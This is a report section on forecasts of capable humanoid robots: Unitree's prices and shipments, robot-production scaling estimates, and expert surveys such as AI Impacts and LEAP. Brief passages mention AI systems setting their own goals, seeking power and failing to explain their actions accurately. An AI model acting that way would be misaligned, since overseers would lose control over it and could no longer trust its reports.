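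Even ten years from now would be 2036, well inside the forecast period. But Suleyman's estimate is about what could be built, and he warns against building it. Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025) reports that he calls superintelligence an "anti-goal" and includes independent goal-setting in his definition of it.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, gave a shorter timescale in a talk at Harvard on 1 December 2025. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025) reports his prediction that AI would be "learning on its own" within four years. He said that people have to tell present systems to learn. His forecast is about AI choosing what to learn, not choosing its final aims. Eight months later, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported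 that AI was automating parts of the research, but people still selected the research goals and checked the results.

In November 2024, Schmidt also said that a system organised around curiosity and seeking power could "at some point" begin to set its own objective functions, the measures it trains against. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a politically partisan site, quotes the remark. Der Spiegel (2026) writes that future AI could set its own goals, but also gives no date.

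Forecasts of AGI are much more common, but they don't predict when machines will set their own goals, because general ability doesn't require that. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI around 2030 and considers 2029 possible. Jaeger's "never" is the firmest estimate in the other direction, though it depends on a definition of agency that many AI researchers would reject.

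None of these estimates comes from a roboticist or concerns a robot in a home. Roboticists have little commercial reason to build a robot that chooses its own goals, since a customer who buys a robot to do the laundry doesn't want it to pursue unrelated goals. Self-directed practice is easier to sell because it could make the robot better at the laundry.

Robots might still gain this ability without anyone in robotics working on it. Eko was an ordinary coding assistant with a memory and a simulated body, and Nvidia has already used similar assistants to write and test programs for real robot arms. If software agents start to keep long-term aims of their own, a robot controlled by one could acquire those aims as soon as its owner installed an update. How well it could pursue them would depend on its physical skill, and in 2026 robots are still not skilled enough for most housework.

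## Unitree's humanoids and how fast robot production could grow

A single robot with general intelligence would be enough for the forecast to come true, but few people would use one unless factories built millions of them. Robot bodies, at least, are getting cheaper. Unitree, a Chinese company founded by engineer Wang Xingxing in 2016, sold its humanoids for an average of 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023. By 2025 the average had fallen 72%, to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times.

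### Cheaper bodies

The 72% overstates the progress, because Unitree had hardly begun selling humanoids in 2023. Humanoids brought in 1.88% of its revenue that year, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives total revenue as 159.13 million yuan, so humanoids earned about 3 million yuan, which is about five robots at 593,400 yuan each. The product also changed. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, was the size of an adult and cost roughly $90,000, whereas its best-selling G1 is the size of a child.

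*China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that Unitree cut its pre-tax price from over $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, and that its gross margin on the G1 is 67% even at the lower price. If so, each robot costs about $9,000 to make, and the price could fall much further. The cheapest G1 lists at 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) and a simpler model, the R1 Air, at 29,900 yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* (2026).

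Much of the saving comes from the actuators, the motor-and-gearbox units that move each joint. They make up 50–70% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Many companies pair a small motor with an expensive precision gearbox that multiplies its force. Unitree uses a bigger motor with a simple gearbox, which can be up to 80% cheaper.

The drawback is heat, which rises with the square of a motor's current (I²R, where R is the resistance of the wire). A motor whose gearbox adds little torque needs a lot of current. The first G1s could hold 2 kilograms at arm's length for only a few seconds. With bent arms they managed two or three minutes, then needed about an hour to cool before resuming real work. Unitree has since made the motors turn more smoothly, packed in more copper and improved the cooling. Even small cuts in current help, since 20% less current means 36% less heat. Knuhtsen and colleagues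 think the G1 is now close to being durable enough for ordinary work, but had no endurance test results to confirm it.

Price is already a minor obstacle for a household. A $12,000 robot that lasted three years would cost $11 a day, less than Tau Robotics charges for 15 minutes of robot cleaning. But no robot yet on sale, at any price, can do most of the housework.

### Who buys humanoids

Unitree built over 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and delivered over 5,500, according to 24 Chasa's *Акциите на китайския производител на роботи Unitree поскъпнаха с над 16%* (2026). Its customers include university laboratories, and Nvidia, Apple and Meta have bought hundreds of G1s for research. More than 40% of its revenue comes from outside China, The Standard reports. In June 2026, when Unitree had shipped nearly 10,000 humanoids, Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated that at least 250 of them, or about one in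 40, were doing paid labour.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids the whole industry makes. Four organisations counted shipments for the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped | Unitree's share of them |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Roughly 5,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000, from Chinese companies alone | Not given |

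The first three are market research firms, whose figures appear in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), Counterpoint Research (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The last figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Part of the disagreement may be over whether to count wheeled robots. Unitree objects that its rival Agibot, which shipped the most, counts robots with a human-like torso on a wheeled base as humanoids.

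Every count shows Chinese companies shipping most humanoids. IDC puts their share at 95% and says Chinese customers bought about 78% of all shipments. Companies elsewhere together shipped roughly 1,250 robots in six months, although Tesla alone had planned to build at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*.

Counterpoint's finding that over 60% of robot shipments went to entertainment, data collection or research covers only humanoids, including wheeled ones. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives the breakdown: 33.6% for entertainment, 27% for data and research, 19% for guiding visitors and similar services, 12.8% for manufacturing and 4.9% for logistics. If Counterpoint had also counted industrial robots, the 60% would have been about 4%.

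Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classes more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". The two firms may simply disagree about whether a robot that a company hires to dance is entertainment or commerce. IDC, whose figures are closer to Counterpoint's, puts research, education, performances and state data-collection centres at 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

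More of the growth now comes from service uses, with theme parks, shops and pharmacies accounting for most of it in the third quarter. Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong parks by the end of the year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) also reports that factories and warehouses were still testing humanoids, and that Unitree's customers mostly bought small batches for research and entertainment.

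The state also props up demand. Fortune (2026) reports that many of China's orders in 2025 came from state-owned companies, and that the government warned of a bubble. Chinese regulators have since slowed stock market listings of humanoid makers while they examine whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects real demand, according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*. Shows and laboratories need a limited number of robots, so today's growth can't continue for long unless humanoids can do useful work.

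### Eleven doublings

Companies shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter, so the year's total should pass 50,000. If output then doubles every d years, after t years it will be:

50,000 × 2^(t/d)

Ten doublings would raise output to 51.2 million robots a year, and an eleventh would raise it to 102.4 million, slightly more than the world's current annual production of motor vehicles.

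| Time per doubling | Output in 2036 | Output passes 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 51.2 million | 2037 |
| Two years | 1.6 million | 2048 |
| Three years | 0.5 million | 2059 |

Output would have to double every 22 months for twenty years to pass 100 million by 2046. At the fastest rate in the table, companies would have built about 205 million humanoids by the end of 2037, enough for every household in the United States but not every household in China.

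Output is growing faster than any of these rates. Counterpoint expects it to triple in 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. Forecasters expect growth to slow after that. IDC predicts over 750,000 humanoids in 2030, which implies doubling roughly every year. Smart Analytics Global predicts half a million, which implies doubling every 16 months. At that slower pace, output would pass 100 million in about 2040.

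The investment bank JPMorgan is more optimistic. It recently raised its forecast for Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%*. But it also raised Unitree's expected market share from 8% to 21%, so its implied world total rose only from about 510,000 to 530,000.

Growth rates usually fall as an industry gets larger, as they have for industrial robots. Factories had 5 million of them in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is about 90 for every humanoid shipped since the start of 2025. Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and the federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Output of robot arms now takes about eight years to double, and at that pace eleven doublings would take about 90 years.

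Most of those arms work in prepared places. The robots that have reached homes in large numbers are vacuum cleaners, which make up most of the 33 million wheeled robots built each year. Arms and vacuum cleaners both sold in large numbers by doing a narrow job well, so humanoids could do the same by handling a few chores, long before they had general ability.

### Gearboxes and factories

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. It assumes that demand and money are practically unlimited and that ordinary people still run the factories.

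Precision gearboxes would be the scarcest parts. A simple humanoid needs about six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. It also needs four cycloidal gearboxes, and world production of 2 million a year sets the same limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. Dexterous hands could make the shortage worse, because Tesla's current design has around 50 actuators in each hand, and robots that complex could need at least three times as many gearboxes.

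New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant can take six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take floor space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas factories and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which is no more than car companies already build and staff.

Denain and Rivière conclude that by the end of 2030, three years after the jump in demand, output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things went unusually well. They checked these estimates against wartime production. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry before the Second World War and took four years to build one, even with huge government spending. In the cases most like robotics,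 sudden demand multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2.

The estimate seems sound for production, but its starting date is an assumption. General models could still barely load a dishwasher in November 2026, so robots are unlikely to be doing most manual work a year later.

### Research done by AI

The main argument for a short wait is that AI will soon do research, and that this will speed up robotics too. The argument has four steps:

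1. AI writes better simulators and world models, so robots can practise more skills without touching anything.
2. It designs better bodies. Unitree's smoother motors came from reshaping magnets and rearranging copper, and a program could test thousands of such designs.
3. It finds better training methods. Nvidia's coding agents have already taught robot arms to install graphics cards.
4. The improved robots work in factories that make more robots, and the data they collect trains the next generation.

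In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This result covers only software research, where an agent can run an experiment and read the result without leaving the computer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had required human intervention.

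Physical experiments are slower because a real robot can only practise movements in real time. World models perform poorly in situations absent from their training data, as Hindustan Times points out, so someone eventually has to collect data on those situations in the real world.

Wear tests are even harder to speed up. Reflex, a robot company in New York, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A test machine that bends a wire once a second would need 231 days to check one design. Bending it ten times a second would cut this to 23 days, but might heat the wire and break it for a different reason.

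A company can collect data and find rare mistakes faster by testing many robots at once. A thousand robots running for a day accumulate nearly three years of operating time. But each robot ages only one day, so the test can't show whether joints will fail in their second year.

Suppose a new model of robot takes 24 months: 12 for design and programming, six for physical trials and six to fit out a production line. If AI made design and programming ten times as fast, the total would fall to about 13 months. Even if they took no time at all, the other steps would still take 12. Development would be roughly twice as fast, which would matter a great deal over twenty years. To speed it up further, AI would also have to shorten the trials, for instance with simulators that predict wear, or robots would have to build the production lines.

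### An industrial explosion

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks robots would do that. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, but he assumes no other new technology.

Binder's calculation uses American government tables from 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. They show how much steel, electricity and machinery is used up in producing more of the same goods. Today a factory owner who doubled the machines would run out of workers. If robots are the workers, factories can make more of them, so the economy can put nearly all its output back into growth. Binder finds that physical output could then double about once a year. Doubling would take under two years with construction delays included, and 20 months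 if people kept half the output. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small part of the total.

The start would be slower because few of the necessary robots or machine tools exist, and electricity supply would take about four years to double. Binder expects robot production to reach tens of millions within a few years.

He answers several objections. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow about twentyfold before there was a shortage of workers, since people who had done the other 19 could move to that one. Companies might be slow to adopt the technology, but a few years' delay matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Governments could forbid it, but any country that allowed it would become much richer than its neighbours.

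The weakest part of the case is the move from cognitive to physical work. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job must already be good at real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could operate a robot. In 2026, however, AI was producing original proofs of open mathematical problems while it still struggled to pick up a plate. Binder can reply that such a system isn't yet AGI by his definition. That keeps the argument consistent, but it means AGI in his sense could arrive well after AI that does most research.

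He also argues that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. The trials in which people steered Physical Intelligence's arms and 1X's NEO only partly support this. The robots weren't fast or reliable even with people controlling them, though poor controls explain some of the failures and delays.

Slowness weakens the economic case for robots less than unreliability does. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it were three to ten times slower than a person and worked 20 hours a day, it would take five to 16 months, which would still make it a good investment. But if someone had to stand beside it to correct its mistakes, it might never pay for itself.

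Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, is even more optimistic about production. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), he compares the material needed for cars and robots, and estimates that companies could reach a billion robots a year within about five years by converting existing industry, mainly car factories. He assumes that a robot initially costs $100,000 and that the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, so ten doublings would bring it to about $10,700. This seems cautious given Unitree's prices, at least for small robots. His five-year timeline seems much less cautious, because Denain and Rivière counted the gearboxes and estimated a hundredth of the output Todd does after three years, even in their more ambitious case.

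By contrast, a contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* points out that Waymo has working technology but still needs years to build cars and win regulators' approval. The contributor also thinks humanoids are nowhere near good enough to replace people. The comparison with Waymo is fair for robots that share space with the public, but a robot in its owner's warehouse would face fewer rules.

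The estimates by Binder, Todd, and Denain and Rivière all start from the point when robots can already do the work, so none of them predicts when that will be. If output reached 5 to 10 million robots a year three years after capable robots appeared, and then doubled every one to two years, it would pass 100 million a year between six and 12 years after they appeared. For output to reach that level by 2046, a robot good enough for most manual work would have to exist by about 2034 in the slowest case, or by about 2040 in the fastest.

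## Surveys of experts on when machines will match people

Estimates of how fast factories could build robots start from the point when robots can do most manual work. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers and, less often, roboticists to estimate when that will be.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of these surveys and has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences three times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people replied in 2016, about one in five of those contacted. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents. In October 2023, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses to that survey, from 15% of the working email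 addresses.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asked its main question in two versions. It asked some respondents, chosen at random, about high-level machine intelligence, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others about the full automation of labour, the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both versions exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both concern what is technically possible, whether or not any company does it. Taken literally, both include physical work, so neither point could be reached without very capable robots.

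| Survey | High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | Full automation of labour, 10% chance | Full automation of labour, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives 2136 instead of 2138 for the 2016 survey, a difference too small to matter.

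Each respondent paired three probabilities with three dates. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. A 50% date is therefore the year when the average probability reaches 50%, even if hardly anyone gave a 50% chance for that year. If half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half gave 10%, the 50% date would be 2047.

In 2023, researchers on average gave high-level machine intelligence just under a 50% chance of arriving by 2046. They gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Interpolating linearly between those figures gives about a 15% chance by 2046.

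### Why the two questions give such different dates

Respondents expected full automation to come 77 years after high-level machine intelligence in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in the 2022 survey and 69 years after in the 2023 survey. It should come no later, because an occupation is a collection of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too.

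Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several explanations. Only respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the other question, respondents had to estimate when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) could be automated and name a job likely to be among the last automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem harder than the abstract phrase "every task" does. Some people may also have estimated when companies would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

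Another of their explanations, which matters more for robots, is that respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but only of mental work when they read "task". If so, the 2047 date is very weak evidence about robots. But the jobs that respondents expected to be automated last count against this explanation. The three largest groups of answers were computing and mathematics with 91, the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. If physical work were the main reason for the late dates, respondents should have named plumbers and electricians more often.

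Averaging could also make the gap look larger than the typical disagreement, because a modest difference in the number of sceptics can move the date a long way. Suppose 30% of respondents gave full automation almost no chance for centuries. The other 70% would have to give it an average probability of 71% before the overall average reached 50%. If the sceptics made up 45%, the rest would have to average 91%, which could take many decades longer.

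### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts also varied what respondents had to fill in. Half saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would be reached. The other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave the probability for each. A consistent person would give matching answers either way.

In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing gave dates that centered on 2040. When researchers were instead asked how likely it was by particular years, their answers put the even chance in 2057. The two-decade forecast period ends between those dates, so whether researchers seem to expect such machines within it depends on how the question was asked. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same effect. Nobody has established which form of the question is more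 accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

One possible reason is that unsure people fall back on cautious answers. They might give a probability of 30% for 20 years from now, which puts the 50% point well beyond 20 years. But if they have to say how many years it will take to reach 50%, they may just write "20".

A third method estimates the date from past progress. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate forward. If a researcher thought the field had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 15. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, or 2042. This method ignores any speeding up, but it also assumes that the last part of the distance is no harder than the first, which driverless cars give good reason to doubt.

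Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, Asian respondents expected it only 11 years earlier than the rest. Seniority and number of citations made little difference to the forecasts.

### Laundry, LEGO, a road race and house wiring

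The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, four of which need a robot body. AI Impacts called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, should it choose to. So nobody has to have done the task yet. The tasks themselves, however, have demanding conditions:

| Task | Conditions | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
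| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothes shop employee | Within ten years | Good quality on simple garments, but too slow |
| Assemble LEGO | Any set, from the pieces and instructions, with non-specialised hardware | Within ten years | Far from met |
| Run 5 kilometres | Beat the fastest human runners through city streets on two legs | Within ten years | Possibly feasible |
| Wire a new house | From a one-sentence description and the information a person would get, with no further human input | 2040 | Far from met |

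Robots have made their most visible progress on laundry. Sunday Robotics' 99.1% success rate with garments may be close to a shop worker's standard. But DYNA's robots take about 90 seconds to fold a shirt, while a practised shop worker needs well under a minute. GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a review from a Geneva science foundation, still lists folding clothes among the tasks that robots struggle with. That is now too sweeping for T-shirts, but to meet the full condition a robot would also have to fold the jeans, dresses and hooded tops that shops sell, and do it all quickly and well.

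The LEGO task is hard because it covers any set, including large ones. If a set has 1,000 pieces and the robot places each one correctly 99.9% of the time, it finishes without an error in only 37% of attempts. The robot would also have to find small parts in a pile and press them together firmly. Epoch AI's review in February 2026 gave low grades to the two most similar tasks, inserting small objects and assembling furniture.

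Running is easier to judge. The humanoid that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds averaged 11.3 metres a second. The best human runners cover 5 kilometres in just under 13 minutes, or about 6.5 metres a second, so speed is no longer the obstacle. The robot would need to run for much longer without overheating, and handle corners and kerbs. A well-funded laboratory might manage that within a year, but this would show good legs and cooling rather than skill with objects.

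House wiring combines most of what is difficult for robots. An electrician drills into walls, pulls flexible cable through gaps and makes connections in places that are hard to see. Epoch AI gave robots a low grade even for the much simpler job of connecting cables inside a computer case.

The order in which respondents expected milestones is as informative as the dates. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a house by 2040, routinely prove publishable theorems by 2045, and solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was produced with AI. The proof may not strictly meet the survey's condition, which allows no further human input, but AI has clearly advanced much faster in mathematics than respondents expected. Wiring a house, which they had expected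 first, still looks remote, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

### Traits of AI systems in 2043

AI Impacts also asked roughly 650 of the 2023 respondents how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The trait most often rated likely or very likely, by 82.3%, was finding unexpected ways to achieve goals, which doesn't require a system to set its own goals.

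Respondents were least confident that AI systems would take actions to attain power, the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Power-seeking wouldn't show that a machine had set its own goal, because it might be acquiring money or computing power to finish an assigned task. The answers also aren't forecasts about robots, because the question covered "at least some" AI systems and a single software agent would be enough.

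Respondents also saw only an even chance that some systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately. If they are right, asking a robot why it did something may not reveal whether it set the goal itself.

### Robotics experts in 2017

AI Impacts recruited from AI conferences and a journal, none of them devoted to robotics. In early 2017, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, surveyed roboticists as a separate group. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) compared 101 robotics experts and 200 AI experts with readers of an article about AI on the news site The Conversation. Walsh's definition of high-level machine intelligence was easier to satisfy than that of AI Impacts. It required a computer to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while AI Impacts required machines to do every task, and more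 cheaply than people.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Occupations at risk within two decades, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 | 29.0 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 | 31.1 |
| Readers of The Conversation | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 | 36.5 |

The roboticists look slightly more cautious than the AI experts, but the difference is too small to rely on. Respondents chose from a list of dates that jumped from 2050 to 2075, and Walsh estimated the medians in between, so the medians of 2061 and 2065 are nearly the same. The difference in the number of occupations wasn't statistically significant. Both groups were clearly more cautious than the readers, who had just finished an article about a program that beat top poker players. That may have made rapid progress easier to imagine.

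Walsh's survey produced dates close to those of Grace and colleagues, who took this as a sign that it matters little which experts one asks. But Walsh asked about an easier target, so his experts should have given earlier dates. They didn't, which suggests that experts respond more to the general idea of human-level machines than to the exact definition.

Survey results also depend on who chooses to reply. Walsh describes an earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, whose 170 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance of machines matching people. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. They were more willing to reply than the other groups and typically expected earlier dates. In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of a leading AI association about superintelligence, a higher standard than matching people.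 Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, and the rest thought it would take longer or never happen.

Drawing a straight line between the dates the roboticists gave for a 10% and a 50% chance gives about a 26% chance by 2046. But they answered before anyone had built a vision-language-action model and before language models could direct a robot. Their estimate is a useful record of what the field believed in 2017, but a poor guide to what roboticists would say now.

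### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make accurate predictions, surveys the same people every month in a newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's 339 experts, who come from universities, industry and elsewhere. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. Recent rounds have covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research.

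The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round on general intelligence that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The round defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

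The dates assume that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chances are lower. A 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20% (0.25 × 0.8), and a 50% chance by 2050 becomes 40%. The same adjustment gives about a one-in-three chance by 2046.

LEAP's forecast is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey. In 2023, researchers in that survey gave a nearly even chance that machines would do every task, including physical ones, by 2046. In 2026, after three years of rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a lower chance to a target that requires no physical work. The groups differ, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers. LEAP also asks when most of its members will agree that AGI exists, which may happen some time after it first exists. Even so, either one of the figures must be badly wrong or many respondents to the earlier survey weren't thinking about robots. An AI that could also do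 physical work would have to meet a higher standard than LEAP's, so the panel's forecast implies that the chance of such an AI by 2046 should be below one in three.

The panel's forecasts of economic growth also make an explosion in robot production look unlikely. In June and July 2026, experts estimated how fast rich countries' economies would grow in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a median answer of 5% a year, which would double an economy every 14 years. The median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Damon Binder calculates that if robots built more robots, output would double about once a year. Either the experts don't expect enough capable robots by 2050, or they don't believe that such robots would make output grow that fast.

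### The disputed scenario question

For one LEAP question, the Forecasting Research Institute gave panel members three detailed scenarios of progress by the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. It asked them what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that it would happen, which is not what the institute had asked.

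The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, explains why the two questions have different answers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks 90% of the panel would pick "rapid" if it happened, and 20% would pick it even if it didn't. The expected share of the panel is then:

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

So this expert should answer 36%, not 23%. Conversely, someone who had the same opinion of the panel but answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. It's also unclear which question each respondent answered. The scenarios filled more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading what was wanted.

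The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas the panel's vote in 2030 will be a definite number. titotal accepts this and agrees that the error doesn't affect the panel's other findings, but recommends also asking people for their own probabilities.

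A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), polled 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists gave a 14% probability to rapid progress by 2030 and 47% to moderate progress. The 14% is lower than LEAP's 23%, as we would expect if titotal's argument is right, but economists may simply be more cautious than LEAP's experts.

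Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, raised another objection, about robots. Even the slow scenario has household robots that can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes by 2030, though they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional guidance. Bouchard put the chance of the whole slow scenario at well under one in 1,000, and argued that using it as the baseline could push people's answers towards optimism. Bouchard cited Metaculus, where the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032.

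The point about baselines is sound, because respondents could not choose a slower option. But the household part of the scenario no longer looks far-fetched. By late 2026 one company's robot had made espresso for hours, and another's had unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a familiar place. No single dependable product does both tasks yet, but there are four years left to develop one.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

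Most forecasters have underestimated progress in AI software. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still expected it to be too slow, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

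LEAP's spring round contains a similar case. The research organisation METR measures AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. When the round opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the round closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress experts expected in eight months had arrived in under three weeks.

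People who already expected fast progress have made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly right. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the group underestimated AI companies' revenue. The group's definition of high-level machine intelligence covers only cognitive tasks, so their success doesn't show how well they would forecast progress in robotics.

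For physical work, however, experts have moved their forecasts later. Grace and colleagues found that respondents had pushed back the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and the later surveys. Those tasks include software as well as robots, but the changes for occupations follow a clear pattern. Respondents moved the dates later for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons, whose jobs involve physical work, and earlier for AI researchers, who work at a computer.

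In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do a truck driver's job better and more cheaply than people by 2027, with retail sales following by 2031 and surgery by 2053. The first of those dates is now close. Driverless trucks work in remote mines, but a truck driver also has to cope with motorway roadworks, which led Waymo to suspend its freeway rides in November 2026.

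Forecasts of single feats have erred in the opposite direction, by expecting progress to be too slow. Benjie Holson expected his hardest robot chores to take a year or more, and Physical Intelligence completed most of them in three months. Metaculus forecasters now expect further quick progress. In *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, 112 of them gave a 74% chance to a robot that costs under $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Unitree already sells robots below that price, and a robot could learn new tasks from video while still failing at many of them.

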